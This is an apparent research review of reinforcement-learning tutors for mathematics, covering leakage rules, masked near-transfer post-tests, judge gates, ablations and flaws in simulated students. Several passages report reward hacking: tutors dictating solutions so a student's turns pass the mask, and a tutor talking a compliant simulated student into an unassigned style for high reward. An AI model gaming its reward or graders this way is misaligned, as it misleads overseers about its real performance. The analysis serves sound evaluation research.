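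If a tutor asks only for 18 ÷ 3 × 10, this is a leak under the rule in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors, because the tutor has stated a key intermediate result. The same rule would count "20 + 4" as giving away 24. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts disclosing the decisive calculation as a leak, along with narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step. Macina and colleagues reject a dialogue if the tutor leaves the student only arithmetic, or if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question.

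The choice of rule can change the result substantially. When Macina and colleagues ran TutorRL and its untrained starting model in their own set-up, TutorRL handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues and the untrained model in 93%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29.3% for the same untrained model. The two teams used different judges and instructions, and Macina and colleagues don't state the penalty weight of the version they tested, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the stricter set-up, though, training against the penalty had reduced handovers by only 10 percentage points. The tutor may have learned little beyond avoiding what its own judge flagged.

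Stricter rules also have a drawback, since telling students something is sometimes good teaching. In the human tutoring sessions behind another benchmark, TutorMoments, roughly 29% of the tutors' moves involved giving answers or solving problems together with the student. Macina and colleagues do not regard those tutors as a model, but a learner who is completely stuck needs some information. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model specialised for tutoring, leaked the answer in only 0.9% of dialogues but raised the solve rate by just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that its training penalised leaking too heavily.

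The deeper problem is that the post-test rewards the tutor for revealing the answer, while the penalty punishes it for doing so. Macina and colleagues point out that how well such a tutor teaches then depends on the balance between the two, which someone has to tune. *PEARL* avoids this conflict by leaving out the post-test and making leakage control one of the eight criteria its judge scores. However, nothing in its reward then checks whether the student can solve the problem. Macina and colleagues keep the test but change what it measures by giving the student a new problem and hiding the tutor's words.

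## Does testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden solve it?

Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden removes most of the reward for telling the student the solution, but a tutor trained this way may still do it. Macina and colleagues found this when they tested the components of their training recipe, EDUARDO. The tutor models had 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained with the same frozen student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

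### A second problem with the same solution

The EDUARDO post-test uses a near-transfer problem, which changes the numbers or story of the tutored problem but keeps its solution structure. Macina and colleagues started from 10,500 BigMath problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one, then solved the variant in a fresh context without seeing the intended answer. They kept the variant only if the model's solution matched that answer.

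The student model then tried each version 16 times. Macina and colleagues rejected a variant if its solve rate was above 0.75 or differed from the original's by more than 0.375. Nearly 99% of the problems had a usable variant. The published set of 8,671 pairs also excludes pairs with a solve rate of zero or above 0.9. The student solves 28.9% of the original training problems and 28.0% of their variants, so the rewriting kept the difficulty about the same.

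Memorising the first answer doesn't help a student on the second problem, but copying the working can. In one of the four pairs that Macina and colleagues print, the student must find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 = 53) and then of 34,034 (2 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 = 50). A student with the first factorisation in its notes already has four of the five factors it needs for the second. The problems in the other three pairs share only a method.

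### One dialogue through the reward

After the dialogue, a program replaces every tutor turn with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's turns unchanged. The student model reads this masked transcript and attempts the new problem 16 times. The placeholders keep the usual alternation of speakers, so an odd format doesn't disrupt the student model's attempts.

In one of the printed pairs, *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The equation gives m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 8. The variant asks for r² − 5r + 10, where *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. Without help, the student solves the variant in 6 of 16 attempts.

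Suppose the student starts on the quadratic formula and gets stuck. The tutor asks what the student can tell from the equation about m² − 2m as a whole. The student writes that m² − 2m is 7, adds 1 and remarks that it never needed *m* itself. Masking hides the tutor's question but leaves everything the student wrote visible. If the student then solves the variant in 11 of 16 attempts, the solve rate has risen from 0.375 to 0.6875, and the normalised gain is 0.3125 / 0.625 = 0.5.

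A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, then reads the unmasked dialogue and applies two pass-or-fail gates, with three votes on each.

- The factual correctness gate fails a tutor that says something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake standing at the end. It also covers garbled output, dialogues with no attempt at teaching, and tutors that get the student to repeat supplied text.
- The no-handover gate fails a tutor that states the answer before the student has written it, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do.

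If either gate fails, the reward is −0.2 regardless of the gain. Otherwise the reward is the gain, reduced if the tutor is long-winded. Each turn has a budget of 150 visible tokens (word fragments) and 512 tokens of private reasoning, and text in a turn that uses twice its budget counts for half. The dialogue above stays within budget and gets a reward of 0.5.

Other ways of tutoring the same problem show what the mask can and can't do. The post-test results here are again made up.

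| What happens | Post-test | Reward without gates | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks about m² − 2m, student works it out | 11 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tutor gives the full solution, student says thanks | 6 of 16 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tutor dictates the solution, student writes it down | 11 of 16 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

A solution that only the tutor has written is hidden before the test, so it earns the tutor no reward. But the tutor can get around this by dictating the solution to the student. If the student writes the same words it would have written after a good question, the masked transcripts and expected scores are identical, and only the judge can tell the two dialogues apart.

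The judge has to be more reliable when honest teaching works less well. Suppose that good questions produce an average gain of 0.3, because they sometimes fail, and that dictation always produces 0.5. If the judge catches dictation with probability *p*, the expected reward for dictation is 0.5 − 0.7*p*. Asking questions has a higher expected reward only if the judge catches more than 29% of dictated dialogues.

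Macina and colleagues saw tutors take this route during development, supplying answers for the student to repeat. They read conversations and had another judge rate how much of the work the student did independently. They don't report how often the finished tutors dictate answers.

### Removing one part at a time

To measure what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor four times, once with the full recipe and three times with one part missing. They tested all four on 494 held-out problems with the masked near-transfer test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged handovers.

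| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogues with handover | Win rate over human teachers (MathDial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without the mask | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The four simulated gains differ little, and each has a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so they are indistinguishable. But the tutor without gates gave the solution away about twice as often as the one with the full recipe.

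Macina and colleagues conclude that handovers neither raise nor lower the tutor's reward. The student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it builds a solution or copies one, so training does not discourage the habit unless the gates penalize it. This is not active exploitation. If the tutor were exploiting the student this way, making fewer handovers would lower its score, but the full-recipe tutor makes half as many with no loss.

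The reward may not have been exactly neutral, because it included a discount for length that the gains in the table leave out. The full-recipe tutor averaged 544 tokens of private reasoning per turn, a little over the budget, and the tutor without gates averaged 398. Telling may therefore have earned slightly more because it took less private reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the tutor without gates already had the habit of handing over or acquired it in training. The untrained 4B model handed over in 17% of dialogues, but that figure may be too low, because 70% of its turns reached the student empty after it used up its tokens on reasoning. The untrained 9B model from the same family handed over in 23% of dialogues, with a fifth of its turns empty. If the 4B model's true rate was close to 23%, handovers became much more common during training. That increase could have come from chance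 drift in a habit that training neither rewarded nor penalized, or from a small reward for telling.

Without near transfer, the tutor can again benefit from telling the student the answer. Its student faced the tutored problem at the post-test, so any answer the student had copied into its own turns was correct. Handovers rose to 47% even though the gates were still in force. This looks more like the leaked test items discussed earlier than like indifference. The benefit was small, though. On the tutored problem, with the tutor's words hidden, this tutor's gain was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the full recipe.

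Hiding the tutor's words has the least evidence behind it. Macina and colleagues mark the last row as unreliable, so its 13% is weak evidence that hiding the words made handovers more common. In that row, 27% of the tutor's turns were empty and a length limit cut short 40% of its dialogues, and they say the row understates handovers as a result. The tutor's overlong reasoning may also explain its lower win rate.

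Macina and colleagues trained each version once, at one model size, and evaluated one checkpoint of each. The intervals around their figures account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. In the earlier TutorRL experiments, raising the penalty weight from 0.75 to 1.0 should have reduced leaks, but they rose by 8 points, probably by chance. The 30-point effect from the gates is therefore fairly convincing, but the 16-point effect of near transfer needs to be replicated.

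### Why one model leaks 29% or 93% of the time

Before it was trained to become TutorRL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29% of dialogues in tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. In tests by Macina and colleagues, it gave the solution in 93%. The problems in both tests came from the same source and were about equally hard for the student, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

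The later tests allowed 22 turns instead of 16, which gives a tutor more chances to leak, but this can explain only a little of the difference. If a tutor with 8 of the 16 turns leaks in 29% of dialogues and is equally likely to leak at every turn, the chance per turn is about 4%. With 11 of the 22 turns, it would leak in 38% of dialogues.

Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in definitions. The 2025 judge mainly flagged tutors that gave away the whole solution, and it could pass one that explained a step in more detail to a confused student. Under the 2026 rule, a dialogue fails if the tutor asks even one question that performs the key step.

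Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a calculator dialogue as good guidance, but its tutor tells the student that the original number must be 9² and asks them to calculate it, which counts as giving away a key step under the 2026 rule. The tutor also confirms a wrong final answer, so the dialogue should fail the factual gate too.

The conversations also differed. In 2026 the student always spoke first and could open with a question instead of an attempt. A tutor that replied by naming the method broke the rule in its first turn. The 2026 tutor prompt warned against this, which should have reduced handovers if it had any effect. The final judge was Gemma3-27B in 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Neither team applied both rules to one set of dialogues, so nobody knows how much each difference contributed.

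The model card for eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, the trained version of TutorRL released for download, doesn't give the model's penalty weight, so readers can't tell which row of the 2025 results its 83% handover rate corresponds to.

### The gain ranks tutors poorly

Macina and colleagues also tested other tutors in the same environment. If the simulated gain measured teaching well, it should distinguish tutors that guide students from tutors that tell them the answer.

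| Tutor | Dialogues with handover | Gain on the new problem | Gain on the tutored problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 9% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 9% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| EDUARDO-14B | 32% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 98% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 93% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | 0.13 | 0.22 |

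They report that every competent tutor produces a gain of between 0.19 and 0.29 on the new problem. Tutors that give away the solution in 83% to 93% of dialogues still produce gains of 0.13 to 0.14, about half that of the best tutor in the table. The untrained Qwen3-14B gives away the solution in nearly every dialogue, yet it falls at the lower end of the competent range, and its gain is statistically indistinguishable from that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never gives the solution away. Training cut the number of dialogues in which the 14B model gave away the solution by two thirds, and its gain rose by only 0.02.

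The gain on the tutored problem, also measured with the tutor's words hidden, seems to detect handovers better, since the three tutors with the most handovers score about half as much as the rest. But it barely separates the tutors in the ablation, where the 4B tutor without gates scored 0.38 and the full-recipe tutor 0.37. The gain may partly reflect how much the student writes, since a student that has just received a complete solution has little reason to write out its own.

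Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the student restated part of what the tutor told it and then read its own restatement during the test. Telling these explanations apart would require a control, such as a tutor that says nothing useful. Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks.

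### What the outside benchmarks add

In tests on two collections of mathematics tutoring dialogues, MathDial and Eedi, the tutor takes over from a human teacher mid-conversation and writes one reply. A scoring model compares this reply with the teacher's. Training raised the 4B tutor's win rate over the teachers from 30% to 78% on MathDial and from 39% to 72% on Eedi. The 9B tutor improved almost as much.

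Some of that improvement may have little to do with teaching, because the small untrained models often failed to finish reasoning and produce a reply. The 27B model rarely had this problem. Its win rate rose from 82% to 89% on MathDial and fell from 84% to 82% on Eedi. The 14B model's win rate barely changed on either dataset.

The scoring model also overlaps with the no-handover gate. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained it to score replies that guide the student with questions and hints above those that give away the answer. It scores single replies, which may be why it misses some of what happens over a whole conversation. The untrained Qwen3-14B outscored the human teachers 70% of the time on MathDial, even though it handed over the solution in 98% of its own dialogues.

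TutorMoments is a better check because it also penalises tutors for helping too little. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced teachers find moments in real tutoring sessions where a pupil needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. The tutor being tested takes over at one of these moments and writes three turns, with a simulated pupil replying in between. A language model then checks whether the tutor gave the support or challenge that suited the pupil at that moment.

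Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with a student model that was not used in training. With a plain prompt, the 27B tutor's scores rose from 0.60 to 0.96 for giving support when needed, from 0.52 to 0.76 for avoiding too much help, and from 0.31 to 0.44 for pushing pupils further, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48. When the prompt explained what the benchmark measured, the leading commercial models scored higher than the tutor on the last two measures.

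These results are good evidence that training changed how the tutor talks, and not only to one student model, but they don't measure learning. Zhang and colleagues found in pilot runs that their simulated pupils learned unnaturally well, and they treat the pupils as placeholders for observing the tutor.

A tutor's benchmark scores can also improve without a test on a new, similar problem with the tutor's words hidden. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the student on the tutored problem, with the accepted part of the conversation in view. A checker keeps the student from seeing any tutor turn that reveals the final answer, but partial solutions get through. The tutor's average teaching score on MathTutorBench still rose from 52.5% to 79.2%. Testing on a new, similar problem may still help, since removing that test gave the 4B EDUARDO tutor its lowest win rate on MathDial.

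The benchmarks built on tutoring dialogues also assume that pupils answer the tutor's questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, analysed 9,490 chats and found that students using educational chatbots in real settings often ignored the guidance and pursued their own goals. A tutor that is good at asking guiding questions is less useful to these students.

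### What training removed

Macina and colleagues classified the 27B tutor's moves in the TutorMoments conversations before and after training. Explanations fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests to justify an answer from 9.0% to 21.8%. Some of these changes follow directly from the gates. No part of the reward is for justification, but a student that explains its reasoning leaves text it can use at the post-test.

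Affirmations stayed rare, at 1.7% before training and 2.0% after. That is what one would expect of a behaviour the reward ignores.

Assigning independent work fell to 0.0%, although both gates allow it. Teachers withdraw their help as a pupil improves so that the pupil learns to manage alone. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefit appears over several problems, whereas their dialogues cover only one. A frozen student also can't become more independent from one dialogue to the next, so the tutor gets no reward for preparing it to work alone. Training on sessions with several problems might lead the tutor to assign independent work again, but only if early practice improved the student's later answers within the same session.

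## Why does a simulated student correct itself whatever the tutor says?

A simulated student often corrects a mistake as soon as the tutor objects to it, because the model playing the student can already solve the problem. The most direct evidence comes from *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), which measures how often the student gives the right answer after different teacher responses to its mistake.

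### Three replies to the same mistake

Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A teacher who spots this error can explain borrowing, and the pupil may then get 57. A teacher who thinks the pupil misaligned the columns will explain place value, which doesn't address the mistake.

Do and colleagues turned this contrast into an experiment. They collected mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a label for the misconception behind it. They told a language model that it was a student who believed the wrong answer, without telling it the misconception. The model then read one of three replies from a teacher:

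- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception that is plausible for the same kind of problem.
- Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong and asks the student to try again.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The teacher then asked what the student now thought the answer was. Do and colleagues call a change to the correct answer a flip, and write F_T, F_M and F_G for the share of cases in which the student flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. Their Selective Flip Score (SFS) is

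SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A student scores 1 if it always corrects itself after the right diagnosis and never after the other two replies. It scores 0 if it corrects itself equally often after all three, or never changes its answer. On one dataset, Qwen3-80B-Instruct corrected itself in 95% of cases after the right diagnosis and in 94% and 93% after the other two replies, so its score was 0.95 − (0.94 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.015.

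The experiment covered seven models and two datasets, Malrule and Eedi. The wrong answers in Malrule follow from known faulty rules. Eedi here means a set of real multiple-choice questions with labelled wrong options, not the tutoring dialogues of the same name. The flip rates below are percentages, in the order targeted / misaligned / generic.

| Model playing the student | Malrule flips | SFS | Eedi flips | SFS |
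|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 / 68 / 59 | 0.09 | 66 / 59 / 51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 / 89 / 73 | 0.10 | 90 / 86 / 78 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 / 93 / 92 | 0.01 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 95 / 94 / 93 | 0.01 | 98 / 96 / 97 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96 / 95 / 95 | 0.01 | 98 / 97 / 98 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95 / 94 / 92 | 0.02 | 96 / 94 / 95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 / 94 / 93 | 0.02 | 97 / 95 / 97 | 0.01 |

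Five of the seven models corrected themselves in at least 92% of cases whatever the teacher said. The two Llama models look more selective, but much of their score has nothing to do with diagnosis. The formula can be rearranged as

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G) / 2

The first bracket is the advantage of a right diagnosis over a wrong one. The second is the advantage of any detailed feedback, even if wrong, over a bare objection. For Llama-3.3-70B on Malrule, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.08, so four fifths of its score comes from reacting to detail.

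### Re-solving and agreement

Do and colleagues conclude that the models playing students mostly re-solve, meaning that they drop the assigned mistake and work out the answer from their own knowledge. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the people they talk to, could not alone have produced the right answer in over 90% of cases, because the teacher was not supposed to reveal it.

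In one example, the student has answered 13 to a problem that asks for x when |x + 1| = −14. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the student, receives misaligned feedback that the bars apply to the whole of x + 1, which is true but irrelevant. The model replies that an absolute value can never be negative, so the equation has no solution. Only the targeted feedback, which the model had not seen in this case, contained that explanation.

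A judge model also sorted the replies by whether the simulated student engaged with the feedback. Students rarely switched to the right answer without engaging, and they usually gave a plausible explanation even when the feedback was irrelevant. The student model is still partly deferring to the teacher, since it gives up an answer it is supposed to believe as soon as the teacher calls that answer wrong. Someone reading the transcript could easily think the student had understood the tutor's explanation.

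Re-solving also explains why stronger models are less selective. A model that can solve the problem needs only a prompt to try again, and all three replies provide one. This ability matters more than size. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than Llama-3.3-70B, but it was less selective and corrected itself after generic feedback on Malrule in 92% of cases, compared with 73% for the larger model.

Do and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between the SFS and F_G, which they use as a stand-in for ability. Part of this correlation arises because the SFS formula subtracts half of F_G. If a student flips in 94% of cases after both misaligned and generic feedback, its score can't exceed 0.06. This ceiling is still a problem for training a tutor, because a good diagnosis can barely improve the result.

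Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, blame role-play for this failure. An instruction to act as a weak student doesn't specify what the student knows, so the model fills the gap with its own knowledge. On a Brazilian science exam where real students averaged 39%, role-played students scored about 82%. Role-played students can also score too low. On a set of third-grade mathematics problems, they scored about 50% and real pupils 83%. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of having a capable model play someone who knows less. Jiang and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular learner would do.

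### Better prompts and an extra turn

Do and colleagues tried prompting the student to consider whether the feedback matched its approach to the problem. The five least selective models still scored between 0.00 and 0.02. Both Llama models rose to 0.14 on Malrule, but mainly because they flipped less often after a bare objection. The advantage of a right diagnosis over a wrong one rose from 0.05 to 0.06 for the 8B model and stayed at 0.02 for the 70B model.

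The students may have failed because they knew their wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. To test whether they lacked commitment to their mistake, Do and colleagues had each model explain the wrong answer in one sentence before the teacher replied. Several of the stronger models could evidently infer the misconception, because their explanations fitted the labelled one well, but they abandoned those explanations at the first objection. The extra turn made Qwen3-4B more likely to switch to another wrong answer or give no clear answer.

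A detailed description of what the student knows might work better. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils built for teacher training. One profile describes a third-grader who has worked out 325 − 74 as 351. It lists what he knows and which mistakes he must keep making, and it instructs him to reject any attempt to teach him borrowing. Xu and colleagues replayed moments when such pupils had shown too much knowledge, using five model configurations. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, the opposite of what Do and colleagues found. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5.5 broke the profile in conversations slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

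The two results are compatible if capable models are better at following explicit restrictions but have little to guide them when a prompt gives them only a wrong answer. However, a simulated student instructed never to learn borrowing can't help train a tutor to teach it. A useful student has to change its answer for the right reason, and that behavior is harder to specify than a fixed mistake.

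### What a tutor would gain from a correct diagnosis

Do and colleagues did not train a tutor against these students, so the effect on training is an inference from the students' flip rates. Suppose a tutor trains with a student that behaves like Qwen3-80B-Instruct on Malrule, and its reward is the share of 16 attempts that the student gets right after one reply. The tutor would receive an average reward of 0.93 for a bare objection, 0.94 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.95 for a right one. It could get 98% of the reward for a right diagnosis just by saying that the answer is wrong.

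The 0.01 difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis is also small compared with the random variation in a single score. With 16 attempts, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 16), or about 0.05. If the tutor makes the right diagnosis in one dialogue and a wrong one in another, the first scores higher about 38% of the time, the second scores higher about 29% of the time, and they tie in the remaining third of cases.

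Training averages over many dialogues, so the incentive is tiny but not zero. About 260 such pairs would bring the average difference to two standard errors, and a run can include thousands of dialogues. But other parts of the reward could easily outweigh it. EDUARDO gives a flat −0.2 for failing a judge's check. If a diagnosis failed that check two percentage points more often than a bare objection, this would lower the average reward by about 0.023, more than the 0.02 that a perfect diagnosis adds.

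The incentive to diagnose correctly is stronger with Llama-3.1-8B, the student in both TutorRL and EDUARDO, where a right diagnosis was worth 0.05 more than a wrong one on Malrule and 0.07 more on Eedi. In the TutorRL and EDUARDO training runs, the model also makes its own mistakes, so an objection is less likely to bring out a correct answer. Re-solving the problem is probably a bigger risk when a strong model plays a weak student.

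It is also unknown how far this behaviour departs from a real pupil's. Do and colleagues assume that a faithful student keeps its mistake after generic feedback, but they did not run the test with people. Some pupils will find a careless slip as soon as a teacher points out that something is wrong. Pupils with a real misconception seem unlikely to correct themselves 93% of the time, and the paper cites research that links teachers' knowledge of misconceptions to learning gains. Running the same test with pupils would show how much of the simulated student's self-correction is an artifact of the simulation.

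Tests of simulated students can miss this fault or even reward it. When Yang and colleagues test how their simulator responds to help, for example, they give it only guidance that leads towards the correct answer, so a student that corrects itself after any guidance would do well.

### Drift over a conversation

The experiments above mostly involve a single reply, but a tutor has many turns to wear a student down, and in at least one case a tutor in training exploited this. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes conversational models trained to adapt to their users, including simulated students with assigned learning styles. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student in this work was easy to talk into a style that was easier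 to teach, which led to significant reward hacking. One tutor settled on "role-playing video", which wasn't among the assigned styles, and still earned a high reward. This case involves preferences rather than misconceptions, but it is direct evidence that a trained tutor can benefit from a compliant student.

To measure how conversation affects a simulated student's knowledge, Xu and colleagues took teacher questions that had made GPT-5.3-chat break its student profile and asked them again, with and without the preceding conversation. On the subtraction task, the model broke its profile 62% of the time without the conversation and 88% with it. On a science task, the figures were 22% and 37%.

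Xu and colleagues' choice of cases exaggerates this difference. They picked conversations in which the same model had already failed, so replaying them would be expected to produce more failures. When the model generated its own earlier replies instead, the rates were 70% and 33%. This fairer comparison still shows more failures in the conversations than on the isolated questions.

Simulated students also lose traits unrelated to mathematics. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms and talk to a simulated friend about their school day. Over nine turns, the visible symptoms of students assigned a high level fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale, but their answers to a questionnaire about themselves hardly changed. If the same is true of misconceptions, asking a simulated student what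 it believes would not reveal that it has stopped acting on that belief.

In longer conversations the decline was much greater. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Without any intervention, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the persona or reminding the model of it slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%. Instructions from a second model, which named the behaviours that had faded, slowed it by 87%. No method stopped the decline completely.

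Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that a model's training to give agreeable responses may make a simulated student more focused and compliant over time. They didn't test this, and a simpler explanation fits some of their results: the free conversations may just have moved away from situations in which symptoms would show. When scripted questions kept returning to those situations, the decline in symptoms almost disappeared. A tutor usually keeps talking about the student's mistake, so this kind of decline may matter less in tutoring than the pressure to correct the mistake.

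Abdulhai and colleagues trained simulated people to be more stable by rewarding them for staying in character. The consistency of their simulated student rose by 20.6%. They acknowledge that this reward may penalise justified changes of mind, which in a tutoring session would include learning.

### Training a student to update selectively

Do and colleagues trained models directly to be selective. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples of how a student should react to each kind of feedback. In these examples, the student corrects itself and explains why after targeted feedback, but after misaligned or generic feedback it keeps its answer, questions the teacher or says it is confused. Do and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 to 7,000 of these examples per dataset. The SFS rose in every case, though by very different amounts.

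| Student model | Rise in SFS on Malrule | Rise in SFS on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.555 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.090 |

The models improved mainly because they changed their answers much less often after misaligned and generic feedback, while largely continuing to change them after targeted feedback. The gains were smaller on Eedi, possibly because it distinguishes more finely between misconceptions, which makes a wrong diagnosis harder to recognise.

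Do and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, this time on the student. After targeted feedback, the student earned 1 for a flip and −1 otherwise. After either other kind, it earned −0.5 for a flip and 0.5 otherwise. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

[(2F_T − 1) + (0.5 − F_M) + (0.5 − F_G)] / 3 = (2/3) × SFS

A student can therefore raise its average reward only by becoming more selective. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, this training made flips more common after targeted feedback but not after misaligned feedback. For Llama-3.1-8B on Eedi, both increased, although the SFS still improved. Another method, training on pairs of good and bad replies, generally added little to fine-tuning.

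When Do and colleagues trained a student on one dataset and tested it on the other, some of the improvement carried over. This suggests the student had learned more than a list of particular mistakes. But GPT-OSS-120B wrote the detailed feedback for both datasets, so the student may partly have learned to recognise how that model phrases a correct diagnosis. Feedback from human teachers would be a stronger test. Both datasets cover only mathematics, where researchers have catalogued many common misconceptions.

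The fine-tuned student learned from single replies rather than whole dialogues, so it might hold on to a mistake after one wrong diagnosis but give it up after the fifth. If its selectivity lasted through a whole dialogue, a right diagnosis could be worth several tenths of a point instead of 0.01, enough to stand out from the noise. Do and colleagues did not train a tutor against this student, so we don't know whether such a tutor would learn to diagnose mistakes or only to imitate the feedback that the student had learned to accept.

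## Can a hint or phrase trigger an answer that a learner would not reach?

Many simulated students work out the right answer after an objection with no explanation. On problems that the student model usually gets wrong, a short hint may have the same effect if it points to a method that the model learned in training but seldom uses unprompted. The tutor may need very few words because the tutor and student models learned from similar text.

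### A one-word hint

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the squares of the roots r and s of x² − 7x + 3 = 0. Vieta's formulas give the sum and product of the roots from the coefficients, here 7 and 3. Since r² + s² = (r + s)² − 2rs, the answer is 49 − 6 = 43. A student model that starts with the quadratic formula has to square (7 + √37)/2 and (7 − √37)/2, and may make a mistake. If the tutor writes only "Vieta?", a novice who has never seen the formulas learns nothing, but the model may switch methods and reach 43, because its training text contained many solutions that use the name.

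To teach the novice, the tutor would have to explain that x² − 7x + 3 equals (x − r)(x − s), and that multiplying out the brackets gives r + s = 7 and rs = 3. A cue only prompts the learner to use steps they already know. In a real lesson, the formulas' name may be enough for a pupil who studied them last month. But a cue exploits the simulator when the tutor is meant for learners who don't know the method.

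The reward doesn't distinguish between naming the method and explaining it. If the student model solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts unaided, and in 14 of 16 after either the name or the explanation, the normalised gain is 0.83 in both cases. Testing on a near-transfer problem would not help, because a model that can already use the formulas can also apply them to x² − 9x + 5 = 0. Hiding the tutor's words removes the name, but the student's turns probably still show the method. EDUARDO's no-handover gate rejects a tutor that names the key method before the student has attempted anything, so a tutor that names it after one failed attempt could pass.

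Experiments outside tutoring suggest that short hints often work as cues. *RLAD* (2025) gave models brief descriptions of useful techniques, but even good descriptions helped only when the model solving the problem was capable enough. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model solved 36–50% of problems without hints and many of the others when given part of a worked line of reasoning. But for 68–75% of the problems, success did not hold steady as the hint grew longer, and extra steps could turn a success back into a failure. *Hint Tuning* concludes that hints activate abilities the model already has. This is plausible, but the hints also contained real solution steps, which may account for some of the benefit.

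Correct content can also fail to help a model. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) estimated how much the first step of a reference solution helped a model on twelve problems, and the estimated benefit was consistently positive for only six.

### How much does a solution depend on the hint?

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to measure part of the difference between a cue and new content. They train one model to write hints for a second model that is learning mathematics. The second model's weights change during training, and it has to manage without hints at the test. Xia and colleagues therefore look for hints that lead to solutions the model might have written anyway. They define the hint reliance of a solution as

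reliance = log P(solution given problem and hint) − log P(solution given problem)

and average it over the correct solutions. In their example, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the model could have found alone. Telling it that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) performs the critical step, so correct solutions depend heavily on the hint.

They prove that

average reliance = log(p_h / p) + D

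where p is the solve rate without the hint and p_h the solve rate with it. D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions.

In the Vieta example, the solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.875, so the first term is log 3.5, or about 1.25. Suppose half of the model's unaided correct solutions already use Vieta's formulas, and after the hint all of its correct solutions do, with no other change. D is then log 2, or about 0.69. If only one unaided correct solution in a thousand had used the formulas, D would be about 6.9. A small D suggests that the hint cued a familiar method, while a large D suggests that it added something, which could be either an explanation or a dictated solution.

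In Xia and colleagues' setup, low reliance on the hint is good because their student can learn to use the method unprompted. But it is a warning sign when a frozen model stands in for a novice, since the hint may have worked only because the model already knew what the novice has yet to learn.

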